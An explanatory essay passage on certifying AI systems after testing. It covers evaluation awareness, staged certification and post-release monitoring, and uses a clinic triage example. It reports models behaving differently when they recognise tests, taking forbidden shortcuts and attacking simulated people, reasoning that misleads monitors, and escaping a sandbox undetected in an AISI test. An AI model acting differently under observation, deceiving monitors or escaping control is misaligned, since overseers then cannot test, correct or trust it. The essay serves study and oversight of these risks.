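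In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

This is a problem for representativeness, because a patient's message or an office task presumably raises that question much less often. But the figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, or that it behaves worse in use. It also comes from one test, and without the corresponding figure for ordinary use it can't show how well the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it considers that it may be in a test, and badly otherwise. If it considers this in 96% of test runs and 90% of real tasks, its failure rate will be six percentage points higher in use than in testing. If it does so in only 5% of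 real tasks, the gap will be 91 points.

Experiments on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested have had mixed results. Hsu and Arnesen found that models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, but that telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring shifted its success rate substantially, with the correct objective and an incorrect one moving the rate in opposite directions.

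A quick experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. When the instructions began by stating that the task measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work covers one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a reason to repeat such checks for every new model.

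cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that developers should report the size and direction of the effect as well as how often models recognise tests. That would help a certifier much more than the 96% figure does. Since the effect can apparently go either way, nobody can correct for it by adding a standard margin.

Bad test results still matter even if the model thought the setting was artificial. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined another incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In simulated versions, the model frequently carried out the attack even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes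 the targets as simulated. When a model recognises a test, a good result is more suspect than a bad one.

### Approving a system in stages

If testing before release can't establish whether a certified error rate will hold in use, the approval process can continue after release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend mainly on staged release, live data and repeated authorisation, although tests before release remain necessary.

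A proposal called dynamic certification describes this in more detail. The certifier keeps a list of which uses are permitted in which contexts and revises it as evidence comes in. Testers first examine the system in a laboratory and through mathematical models, while design changes are still cheap. Next, they run it in real surroundings under close control and deliberately put it into difficult conditions to find out where it fails. Finally, the system enters ordinary use within the limits on the list, and the certifier gradually reduces monitoring. A bad result at any stage can send the system back to an earlier one.

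At the clinic, the first entry on the list might be "sorting typed messages from adults, with a nurse rereading everything marked as routine". If that goes well, the nurse could reread half of those messages, then a tenth. The list can also get shorter. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that state regulators barred Waymo's cars from California freeways the day before the November storm, after a series of safety incidents.

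A cautious certifier would roughly double the total use at each stage. After *n* messages without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*, so another *n* messages should produce no more than about three misses on average. Going straight to 100 times as many could produce 300.

The rule works only if each stage resembles the next. A trial held in summer, for example, won't include a winter epidemic. Proponents compare dynamic certification to the US Food and Drug Administration's practice of approving a drug for limited use first and widening the approval later. The comparison is helpful, but it makes dynamic certification look better than it is, because a drug remains the same substance after approval, while a developer may change a model every month.

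### Keeping a certificate valid

A monitor can look for new kinds of input or for failures, and new kinds of input are much easier to detect. The clinic receives about 2,740 messages a day. If 1% of them were about a new complaint, there would be 27 on the first day, and anyone sorting the messages by topic would soon notice. If instead the miss rate tripled from 300 to 900 per million with no visible change in topics, clinicians who reread 200 random messages a week would wait nearly six weeks, on average, to see the first miss. They couldn't conclude much from one miss, since even at the old rate they would expect to find one every 17 weeks.

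Monitoring AI agents is harder still, because an agent's own account of its actions can mislead the monitor. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents, but that some monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

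For example, 凤凰网 reports that AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an enclosure meant to limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested the model without the usual safeguards and measured what it can do when told to, which may be very different from what it does unprompted.

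A certificate can also list conditions that void it, but these must be chosen carefully. Suppose the clinic's certificate lapsed as soon as a shift could raise the miss rate from 0.03% to 0.05%. By the inequality, a shift of 0.02%, or about one unusual message every two days, would be enough. No monitor could reliably detect this, and almost any ordinary week would break the condition. More practical conditions are events that people can recognise, such as a new version of the model, the introduction of photographs, or a week in which more than 2% of messages concern unfamiliar complaints, although these protect only against changes that somebody thought of.

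A fresh test after every update is safest, but comparing the old and new versions takes less work if they agree on nearly everything. The certifier runs both on 100,000 fresh messages, and clinicians read only those that the two versions label differently. Reading 200 of these would take less than four hours, compared with 167 hours for a new test of 10,000. If the clinicians find no urgent message that the old version caught and the new one missed, the update adds at most 30 misses per million, and the limit rises from 300 to 330. (Each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, so the sum holds with at least 90%.) The old limit must still be valid for the current mix of messages. The method doesn't work for a model that writes replies, because two versions will hardly ever produce the same text.

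When a situation lies outside the domain, the system needs a fallback, such as stopping the car or passing the message to a nurse. Waymo's suspension of service in the storm was a fallback for the whole fleet, though it came after several cars had got stuck. A fallback also has to work when many systems need it at once. Fifty cars waiting for help on the same few streets can block an ambulance, where one would only be a nuisance. At the clinic, if 1.2% of messages concern unfamiliar complaints, a nurse receives 33 a day and can read them in about half an hour. If an epidemic raised the share to 10%, the nurse would receive 274 a day. With one hour to spare, the nurse would leave 214 unread, and many of those could be urgent.
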